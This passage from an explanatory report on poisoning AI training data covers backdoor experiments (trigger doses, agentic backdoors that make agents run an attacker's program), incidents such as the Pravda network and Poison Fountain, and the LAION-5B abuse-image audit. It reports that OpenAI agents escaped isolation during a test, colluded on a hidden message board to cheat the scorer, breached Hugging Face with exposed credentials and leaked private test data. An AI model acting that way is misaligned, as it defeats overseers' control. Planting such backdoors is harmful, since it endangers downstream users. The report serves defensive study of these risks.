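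The earlier results also fit this account. In Zhang's experiments, the gibberish attack clearly worked with one million poisoned tokens, and the next lower dose tested was 100,000 tokens. In Souly's, it worked with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. The results agree only roughly, because the two teams used different documents and Zhang's team measured the effect after fine-tuning.

### Why clean data does not dilute a backdoor

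A likely reason for the result is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make the model ignore the trigger. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset any dilution of the poisoned data. But training the same small model on half or double the data also gave similar results, so model size is probably not the whole explanation.

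The team checked the result on a different behaviour. It took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued the training with examples in which a trigger made the text switch from English to German. The poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting more of them in a single batch (the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment) made each one less effective. The researchers think a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

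Graf and colleagues provide a further check that they did not set out to make. In their brand-preference experiment, they set the dose as a share of the corpus and gave every model about 40 training tokens per parameter. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens in each run. The table pairs runs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens but very different poisoning rates. The last column gives the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model preferred the attacker's brand before any fine-tuning:

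| Poisoned tokens | Model size (parameters) | Poisoning rate | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 |
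| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 |

The poisoning rates in each pair differ by a factor of ten, but the shifts are close in every pair except the second. The number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift much better than the rate does. This attack had no trigger, so the pattern may extend to any narrow subject that clean text seldom covers. Few documents compare Citroën with Renault, and those that do would not all agree.

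The rate still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose compared with that of a matching clean model. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training length. In this kind of attack, the poison competes with clean data on every subject, so its share of the corpus determines the damage. The researchers deliberately used larger shares of poison than backdoor experiments do.

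The researchers were surprised that the exponent a was not a whole number. They prove that, starting from a clean model at its optimum, the damage should grow with the square of the poison share (a = 2) if the training objective changes smoothly with that share. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, a fractional exponent appeared when rare examples carried much of the useful information and the learning procedure limited the influence of extreme examples. They offer this as a hypothesis for language models.

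### Images with captions the attacker cannot change

Carlini and colleagues ran one training experiment to test whether controlling expired domains was enough to change a model. Earlier attacks had assumed control of both images and captions, but someone who buys a domain controls only the images. The team therefore chose links whose captions already suited the attack. For example, to make a model mistake a certain picture for a dog, an attacker can find links with captions about dogs and replace the images at those links.

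The researchers picked suitable captions for images on domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a CLIP model, which learns to match images with text. They tried to make the model assign a particular image to a wrong category, which worked 60% of the time. They also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify a particular harmless image as unsafe, which worked more than 90% of the time.

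The 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, one fortieth of the 0.01% that the team had used as a yardstick when it priced the domains. This result is hard to compare with the 250 documents because each attack targeted one chosen image and had no trigger that would work on others. The experiment shows that a very small share can be enough in a dataset of 400 million images, but not how the requirement changes with the size of the dataset, because the team trained only one model and did not vary that size.

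### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues tested poisoning during fine-tuning, which uses much less data than pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, on ordinary requests, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that ended in a trigger and received a harmful answer. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. One model that they examined closely had seen 100 poisoned examples among 1,000. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and still refused those without it.

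The researchers found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. For the switch from English to German, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

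success rate = (2/*n*) raised to the power 0.9^*b*

Under this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one is best treated as a summary of the runs.

The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only while the other settings stay the same. When the team changed the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example adjusts the model, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. Poison at the start of fine-tuning lost nearly all its effect by the time the Llama model had seen 100,000 clean examples, whereas poison spread evenly through the data remained effective.

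Adding clean data may sometimes help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, and that this can happen without an attacker. The experiments used small open models and mostly harmless traits, such as preferring owls or acting like someone from the 19th century.

### How much survives later training

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive whatever the developer does to the model afterwards. Souly and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which pretraining continues on clean text. They trained the poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps, and the German backdoor weakened slowly. How fast it faded depended on how they had spread the poisoned data, but there were too few runs to explain the difference. In one run, the clean training also made the backdoor more precise. At first the model sometimes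 switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped. A tester who entered something close to the trigger would then have been less likely to discover the backdoor.

Fine-tuning had a much stronger effect. The team trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This test favours the developer, because the new examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, which a real developer would not know. The researchers say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic fine-tuning.

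Fine-tuning also weakened the brand preferences in Graf's experiment, most of all in the larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it reduced the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model, from 20.7 to 0.9 in the one with 709 million parameters, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the one with 1.3 billion. Each score comes from only 20 test questions per pair of brands, so the one to three points left in the larger models may be noise. The team also tried poison without labels such as "Q" and "A", which looks most like an ordinary comment. After fine-tuning, it left no clear effect in the two largest models.

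An experiment from October 2026 suggests that this pattern does not hold generally, and that poisoned pretraining data could still threaten large chatbots. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with poison only in the pretraining data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. After pretraining, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all with clean data. In the reinforcement learning stage, the models practised command-line tasks and received a reward for correct results.

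The wording of the poison made a large difference. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in a made-up conversation, as in Zhang's experiments. Others described it as a fact, such as a software update note saying that a certain folder now requires the attacker's command. For the largest model and the more effective trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts when the documents described the behaviour and 3.2% when they demonstrated it. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on clean conversations overwrites a model's habit of responding in a certain way but does not correct false information it has learned.

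The trigger mattered too. The more effective one was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a computer at that company without the attacker doing anything. It also worked for paths that were not in the poison. The other trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it:

| Model size (parameters) | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
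|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are for a poisoning rate of 0.1% and use a generous definition of success. The team ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. The researchers argue that this is reasonable because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of runs, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

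Larger models were more vulnerable in Hu's experiment but kept less of the poison in Graf's. The experiments differ in too many other ways for model size alone to explain the contrast. Hu's planted a specific command tied to a specific cue, while Graf's planted a mild preference that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations could easily disturb. The model sizes tested overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. The behavior the attacker wants to teach and the way the poisoned data presents it seem to matter at least as much as model size.

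Hu's results also limit what one can conclude from the figure of 250 documents. The number needed may stay nearly constant as the corpus grows, but it varies with the behaviour and with later training. The team reduced the dose for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, using one run at each dose. Success fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest dose was 2,500 documents with about 500,000 tokens in total. Its effect was faint, although it was slightly larger than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish in Souly's models.

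### From 250 documents to web pages

The earlier estimate divides the 250 documents by the 0.13% inclusion probability for comments, which means an attacker would have to try about 192,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 comments into the corpus. Only about 3.4% of those pages would have a comment section, so the attacker would post roughly 6,500 comments.

However, the two numbers come from very different texts. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, and were mostly gibberish, while the comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the effect depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker needs 420,000 ÷ 50 = 8,400 comments in the corpus, which means trying about 6.5 million pages and posting some 220,000 comments. If it depends on the number of separate encounters with the trigger, the lower figure could be nearly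 right even for short comments. Souly and colleagues did not vary the length of their documents, so their results don't show which is true.

An attacker could write longer comments, but the 0.13% figure would not necessarily apply to them. The filters are applied to the whole page, and a comment of 1,680 tokens would make up much of its text. Several hundred random tokens might well fail the tests for odd symbols or low quality that a short, readable comment passes. A comment also shares its document with someone else's article, whereas the poisoned text in Souly's experiments was in separate documents.

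Graf's own training runs suggest that the higher figure applies when the aim is to shift a model's brand preference. The lowest dose they gave their largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments. It moved the model's brand preference by 11.2 points before fine-tuning but only 2.3 points afterwards. An attacker would have to try about eight million pages to get that many comments into the corpus. Therefore, 192,000 pages is closer to a lower limit for a simple backdoor than to the number needed to change a finished chatbot.

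### Larger models and subtler behaviour

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many. The 250 documents would make up 0.000007% of the text in a corpus that size. The trend so far suggests that they might still work, but that is an extrapolation. Hu and colleagues also note that many developers now train models on selected high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and that the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

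Researchers have had the most success planting simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, switching language or issuing a fixed command. Experiments often use these behaviours partly because a computer can check them automatically. A more worrying backdoor would make a coding assistant insert a subtle security flaw suited to each program it edits. The assistant would have to understand the program and invent a new flaw each time, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned data can teach this as durably as a memorised command. Zhang's failed jailbreak is a reason for doubt, although the models in that experiment may have been too weak.

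Hu's agents went through a complete course of later training, which earlier pretraining experiments had lacked. But the team assembled that training from public datasets, and a commercial developer's version may be much longer and include tests designed to expose bad behaviour. Outsiders cannot run the experiment on a commercial model because they lack the companies' data and the money to train a model of that size. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large training runs and check which ones survive in the finished model.

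## Recorded attacks and campaigns against AI data

Researchers ran those training experiments on private copies of datasets, so the results can't show whether anyone has poisoned data that other people use. The evidence for that comes from incidents, and news reports often treat very different incidents as the same thing. "Poisoned AI" may refer to a break-in at a company that hosts data, a flood of propaganda on the web, or a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. To tell these incidents apart, it helps to ask whether someone compromised the data source, whether the content reached a training corpus, whether a model changed as a result, and who is making these claims.

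| Case | Source compromised? | Content in a training corpus? | Model changed? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI repository, May 2026 | No, a stranger uploaded it | No sign of it | No sign of it | A security company, through the press |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Yes, but the company found no altered public datasets | No sign of it | No sign of it | The two companies involved and, on some points, outside investigators |
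| Pravda network | No, it runs its own websites | Plausible but unmeasured | Chatbots repeated its claims, possibly through live search | Auditors and academics, who disagree |
| Nightshade | No, artists alter their own pictures | Unknown | Only in experiments | Researchers |
| Poison Fountain | No, website owners serve it willingly | 14 documents reached Common Crawl | Unmeasured | Academic researchers |

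### A fake repository on Hugging Face

Anyone with an account can publish on Hugging Face, so the simplest attack is to upload something harmful under a trustworthy name. In May 2026, a repository posing as OpenAI's reached first place on the site's trending list. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026), it delivered an infostealer, a program that steals passwords and other credentials, to 244,000 users. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it. Hugging Face scans repositories for malicious code, but this repository's script fetched the malware from another server when it ran, so a scan of the repository's files would have missed it.

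The repository offered a model, not a dataset, and its payload was code. The attack could still have led to poisoned data, because someone who steals a publisher's credentials can change files that other people already trust. CipherWatch advised users to alert their security teams if the affected machine had access to shared code repositories or credentials for publishing software.

### The Hugging Face breach

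Two months later, an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face itself, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dataset exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets, which let the intruder run code on one of the servers. The intruder then gained wider access, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

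In its statement of 16 July, the company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its published software was clean. It fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials. It knew that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, but did not yet know whose system it was.

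OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet, but they found a way out and began searching other companies' systems for help with the test. They found 14 Hugging Face user credentials left exposed online, all with permission to change files. An agent later used such credentials in the attack that let it run code on the hub's servers.

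Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour. They describe this work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials. Greenblatt does not list changing training data among the reasons.

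The breach therefore compromised a data source, but no data poisoning is known to have occurred. Hugging Face's later timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to the timeline, the intruder accessed only five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related test, and no other public models, datasets or packages were affected. This is firmer than the company's 16 July statement that it had "found no evidence" of tampering.

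The public evidence that nobody altered the datasets comes mainly from Hugging Face itself, although the company had help from outside forensic specialists and the agents' motives make deliberate poisoning unlikely. The METR and Redwood investigators' report doesn't confirm that the datasets were unaltered, because the investigators had agreed with OpenAI to leave out the extent of the compromise.

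OpenAI reports that some of the agents copied private evaluation data hosted on Hugging Face into a public dataset there. Nobody has suggested that they meant to influence a model. However, if a developer had trained a future model on that dataset, the model could have learned material from a test it would later take, which would have made its score less reliable.

### What control of a hub would allow

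The malicious dataset carried a code payload, which did its damage when a server processed the dataset. But an intruder who uses a code payload to take over a hub can then spread learned payloads from the hub.

If the intruder had wanted to plant the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a simple backdoor in the pretraining experiments, posting them as comments might have meant trying about 190,000 web pages. Someone who can edit a finished dataset on a hub only has to add the 250 documents, because the publisher has already filtered the data. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets them, unless their own filters remove them.

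A hash would reveal the change only if the user had obtained it from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, because someone who controls the hub may be able to replace both the dataset and a hash stored next to it. A user who had kept an older copy or its hash could notice the difference, but a first-time user would have nothing to compare.

The intruder could also have added malicious code to popular repositories and waited for developers to run it, as in a traditional watering-hole attack. In the July incident, the agents targeted the hub itself and showed no sign of targeting its visitors, but they gained some of the access needed to attack those visitors. Even without the breach, anyone who found the 14 exposed user credentials could have changed files in those users' accounts.

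### The Pravda network

Propagandists who can publish enough of their own material don't need to break into anything. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper of the same name, is a Moscow-based group of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

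Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder cites traffic data that put one of them at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. This is one reason to suspect that the network writes for machines. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming", refers more cautiously to a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda. A network that republishes automatically, at little cost, might also produce millions of unread articles without any such intent.

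NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested whether the network's false claims had reached chatbots. According to heise online's *Poisoning training data*, it asked ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, about 15 false stories that 150 of the network's websites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of cases.

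*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. It tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. According to the University of Technology Sydney's account of the dispute (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites. The UTS writer also tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, in a test the writer describes as anecdotal. Both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

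The two rates don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different questions, products and dates, and companies change their chatbots often. NewsGuard started from stories that the network was known to have spread, which is a sensible way to look for failures but gives a high estimate of how often an ordinary user would meet one. The academic study was small, and its researchers present it as a preliminary audit. Neither percentage is a fixed rate for chatbots in general. Together, the studies show that chatbots do sometimes repeat the network's claims, at a rate that depends heavily on what the user asks.

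The academic study also attributes the chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, not to successful manipulation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search mostly turns up unreliable ones. If only Pravda sites have written about an invented incident at a military base, a chatbot that searches for the incident will find them. On this account, the 3.6 million articles would have little effect on well-covered subjects, even if the network published many more.

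The two explanations can overlap, since someone who invents a story also creates the data void around it. Lawfare says the Russian operation Storm-1516 passes a story through layers of fringe outlets until it appears in search results, where AI systems pick it up. A data void explains why the false claim has no competing sources, but doesn't show whether anyone planned it that way.

### Training or live search

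Many chatbots search the web before answering, so a false claim in an answer may come from the model's training data or from a web page retrieved seconds earlier. Only the first is training-data poisoning. Blocking the website stops the chatbot from retrieving the claim there, but does not remove it from a model that has already learned it.

Reports on the Pravda network often mix propaganda that crawlers collect for training with propaganda that chatbots find in live searches. heise online describes both. Meduza quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests search. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, later defined LLM grooming as publishing on a large scale so that content enters what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", which fits search better than training.

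Timing can sometimes show whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or found it through search. In Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a technology journalist describes spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app repeated the claim. Developers take months to collect data and train a model, so the app must have found the page through search, despite the post's title. Similarly, a chatbot that repeated a story from February 2025 in the NewsGuard audit, published on 6 March, had almost certainly found it through search. The audit's stories from 2022 and 2023 could have come from either training or search.

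Links in an answer also suggest that the chatbot found the material through search, and according to the Bulletin, some major chatbots cited Pravda content. The clearest test would be to ask the underlying model the same questions with search switched off, and compare its answers with those of a model trained before the stories appeared. The reported rates of 33% and 5% describe the chatbots' answers, and cannot by themselves show whether the stories came from search or from training data.

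Some of the 3.6 million articles may well be in training corpora, since crawlers copy obscure websites too, but they would be a tiny part of any one corpus. Olmo 3's developers started from 252.6 billion web documents, about 70,000 times as many. Developers who remove near-copies would also discard many of the network's articles, because it republishes other people's material. However, the training experiments suggest that the number of examples on a narrow subject can matter more than their share of the whole corpus. A few hundred articles about an event that no one else describes could influence a model more than a million articles about the war in general.

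### Nightshade

Some people poison data openly, as a protest against AI companies or a defence against them. In January 2024, a research group released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. People see almost no difference, but a model trained on enough of these pictures learns the wrong thing about what they show. Artists use such tools to stop AI companies from copying their work. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times within five days of its release.

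The evidence for Nightshade's effect comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues' study of anti-AI tools cites the Nightshade researchers' finding that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, making it produce the wrong kind of picture for that prompt. The poisoned images have to reach the model intact, though. Later studies found that protections of this kind weaken when developers adapt their training, or even just enlarge the images with upscaling software.

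Users of AI image generators have also tested these protections. Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit communities that support or debate AI and found 31 posts about removing, bypassing or training on altered images. In 14 of them, somebody offered software to remove the alterations or reported that the alterations had failed in a training test. These tests were informal and run by people with an interest in the result, but their findings agree with the academic studies. The download figure does not show whether any commercial image generator got worse.

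### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which came to public attention in January 2026, has a more hostile aim. According to Futurism, its website says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An unnamed member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. Futurism repeats this claim without offering independent evidence.

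Website owners who support the project set up their sites to forward AI crawlers' requests to the service. The crawlers then receive its faulty text and code instead of an ordinary page, while human visitors see nothing unusual. Because this material comes from a central service, the developer can change it on every participating site at once. Zhang and colleagues counted 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

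The researchers also checked by hand whether the output is as faulty as its makers intend. Of 158 text samples, 69.6% contained at least one defect, close to the rate for code. One sample was a fluent report of a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. Language models did poorly at finding the same defects. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the human reviewers scored 0.92 among themselves, while six language models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts.

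Most of the output never gets anywhere near a training corpus, as far as the researchers could establish. They collected eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving generated content, then searched for them in the Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026. Five had left no tool output in the archive. One of those blocked AI crawlers, which defeated its own purpose, and another was an independent Poison Fountain site that Common Crawl had never recorded. The three that did appear were all run by the tools' own developers:

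| Source | Distinct documents in Common Crawl |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 55 |

The team also found one Nepenthes page from early 2025 in the published FineWeb dataset, a rare confirmed case of output from a deployed anti-AI tool reaching a dataset made for pretraining. One page is a minimum, because the search could only find addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Commercial crawlers may have collected more, but their operators don't publish what they store.

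The same method could show how much of the Pravda network's output is in public datasets. It requires only a list of the network's sites, so no company would need to cooperate.

It is unknown whether Poison Fountain has changed any model. Zhang and colleagues studied what reaches the archive and what passes filters, but not what a model learns from it. Pretraining experiments suggest the effect so far is very small. The 250 documents that plant a backdoor all pair the same trigger with the same response, while Poison Fountain's documents contain different errors on different subjects and so don't reinforce one another in the same way. They are meant to cause general damage, which depends on their share of the corpus, and 14 documents among billions is a share close to zero.

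Somebody would also have to upload the code to a site such as GitHub, because the filtering pipeline that accepted most of it takes code from software repositories, not from crawled web pages. At least one other tool, Slopinator, already puts poisoned code into repositories and uploads them. Supporters of these tools disagree about whether the output passes the filters used on training data. In 11 of 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about the tools, they asserted that it does, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

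### Harm to bystanders

The main objection to poisoning as protest is that it may harm people outside the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the serious danger lies in less visible systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks. A poisoned medical chatbot, for example, might give good advice on everything except one condition. The article also argues that chatbots already make enough mistakes, and that deliberately feeding them false information adds to those mistakes without protecting any artist's livelihood.

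The objection is stronger against Poison Fountain than against Nightshade. Artists who use Nightshade alter only their own pictures, and a developer can avoid the damage by not training on them. Poison Fountain is meant to damage AI systems in general, including those of developers who had permission to use everything else in the corpus. Public archives also collect its output, and the universities and small companies that depend on those archives may have less money for filtering than the large laboratories the protesters oppose.

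A supporter could fairly argue that the developer is responsible for what the model learns because it chose to train on unchecked pages, but that does little to help a patient who gets bad advice. Nobody has measured any harm from the protest, so for now the objection that it hurts bystanders concerns what would happen if it succeeded. Protesters can't easily use this as a defence, because the protest's weakness protects the companies as well as bystanders.

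### Claims of a poisoned model

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone altering a widely used model through poisoned public pretraining data, though security companies sometimes write as if there were many. Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems, says that poisoning stopped being abstract in 2025. Its first example is a case it calls Basilisk Venom, in which it says hidden prompts in GitHub code comments poisoned a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on that code. Even if that account is accurate, it describes fine-tuning, so it would not show that poisoned public data had reached a model through pretraining.

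Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, from another security company, also calls the threat "no longer theoretical". It cites the malware in the trending Hugging Face repository and a study in which researchers themselves replaced 0.001% of the training tokens. The malware is a code payload and the study is an experiment, so neither is a recorded attack on a model's training data. The page's more useful finding is that none of the analyst reports or surveys the company checked gave a figure for how often data poisoning happens.

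### Why silence is weak evidence

How much the lack of a confirmed case should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real attack would be to come to light. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at any reports, that someone has poisoned a particular model, and let *q* be the chance that such an attack would have become public by now. If there are no false reports, the probability of an attack after hearing nothing is

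*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*).

For illustration, suppose *p* is 20%. If nine out of ten attacks became public, the absence of reports would lower the probability to about 2%. If only one in twenty did, the probability would still be about 19%. The second case is probably more realistic for a carefully made backdoor.

In the Hugging Face breach, the intruder's code left thousands of traces in the company's logs, an automatic system flagged them, and the company published an account within days. A learned payload leaves no such trail, because the developer copies a poisoned page like any other. Most users who happen to enter a backdoor's trigger and get a strange answer will take it for an ordinary chatbot mistake.

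An investigator who suspected an attack would need the training corpus, which most commercial developers keep private, and even having the corpus might not be enough. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack whose poisoned examples can't be filtered out of a dataset even by someone who knows exactly how the attacker inserted them. The amount of poison can also be very small. Carlini's team searched only two datasets for signs of past attacks.

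The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against crude attacks than subtle ones, because ordinary tests tend to expose crude attacks. Outside auditors noticed chatbots repeating the Pravda network's claims without access to any company's data. There may also have been few attempts so far. An attacker who poisons pretraining data may wait years without ever learning whether it worked, whereas a claim posted on a web page can appear in chatbot answers the next day.

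## What audits have found in published datasets

Poisoned examples can also stay hidden because few people examine a dataset before training on it. Researchers who inspected some widely used datasets found illegal images, identity documents, working passwords and many wrong licence labels. Most of this probably got in by accident, because crawlers collect whatever people have put online. But if such material can stay in a popular dataset for years, deliberately planted material could too.

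### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was withdrawn after the Stanford Internet Observatory inspected it. Developers had used this list of image links to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the images.

The main method was hash matching. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes of known abuse images, so an investigator can check a dataset by looking up each image's hash, without viewing the image. Thiel used both cryptographic and perceptual hashes, such as those from Microsoft's PhotoDNA. A perceptual hash describes how a picture looks, so it usually still matches after someone has resized or recompressed the file. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find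 candidates missing from the databases. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

The search produced 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers had examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the list, and thought the confirmed number was probably "a significant undercount". That number can't be scaled up to the whole list, because the entries apparently weren't a random sample. Scaling it up would give more than 180,000, but LAION later checked the whole list and matched only 2,236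 links.

LAION had filtered the dataset for illegal content before releasing it, but had some warning that its filters might not be enough. 404 Media found public chats from as early as 2021 in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their datasets contained child abuse images, and Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023. LAION withdrew the dataset only in December, when Stanford was about to publish its findings. LAION complains that it learned of them from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

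LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. British and Canadian child-protection organisations gave it about 16 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with the image hashes it already had as a precaution against poisoning, so it could remove the 2,236 links without opening them.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links are probably dead. Its statement that this number refutes claims of many thousands is too strong. LAION used cryptographic hashes, which miss a known image if the file has changed at all, and at least 1,400 of the 3,114 hashes from Thiel matched nothing in its records. Comparing a dataset with a list of known images also can't count the unknown ones. LAION concluded that current filters alone can't guarantee a clean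 dataset, and advised others to obtain such hash lists before they publish.

### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

Withdrawing LAION-5B stopped new downloads from LAION but did not remove existing copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images in their copy unless they had taken "extraordinary measures". The Stanford researchers urged people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or to have an intermediary clean them, according to Fortune (2023).

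LAION's new release gives these people a way to clean their copies, though LAION can't make them do it. They can compare the old list with the new one and delete every entry that is missing from the new one. To keep this comparison from revealing which links lead to illegal images, LAION also removed about 65 million other entries, which a classifier had scored as very likely to be unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. As a result, only about one in 29,000 removed entries is a suspected abuse link.

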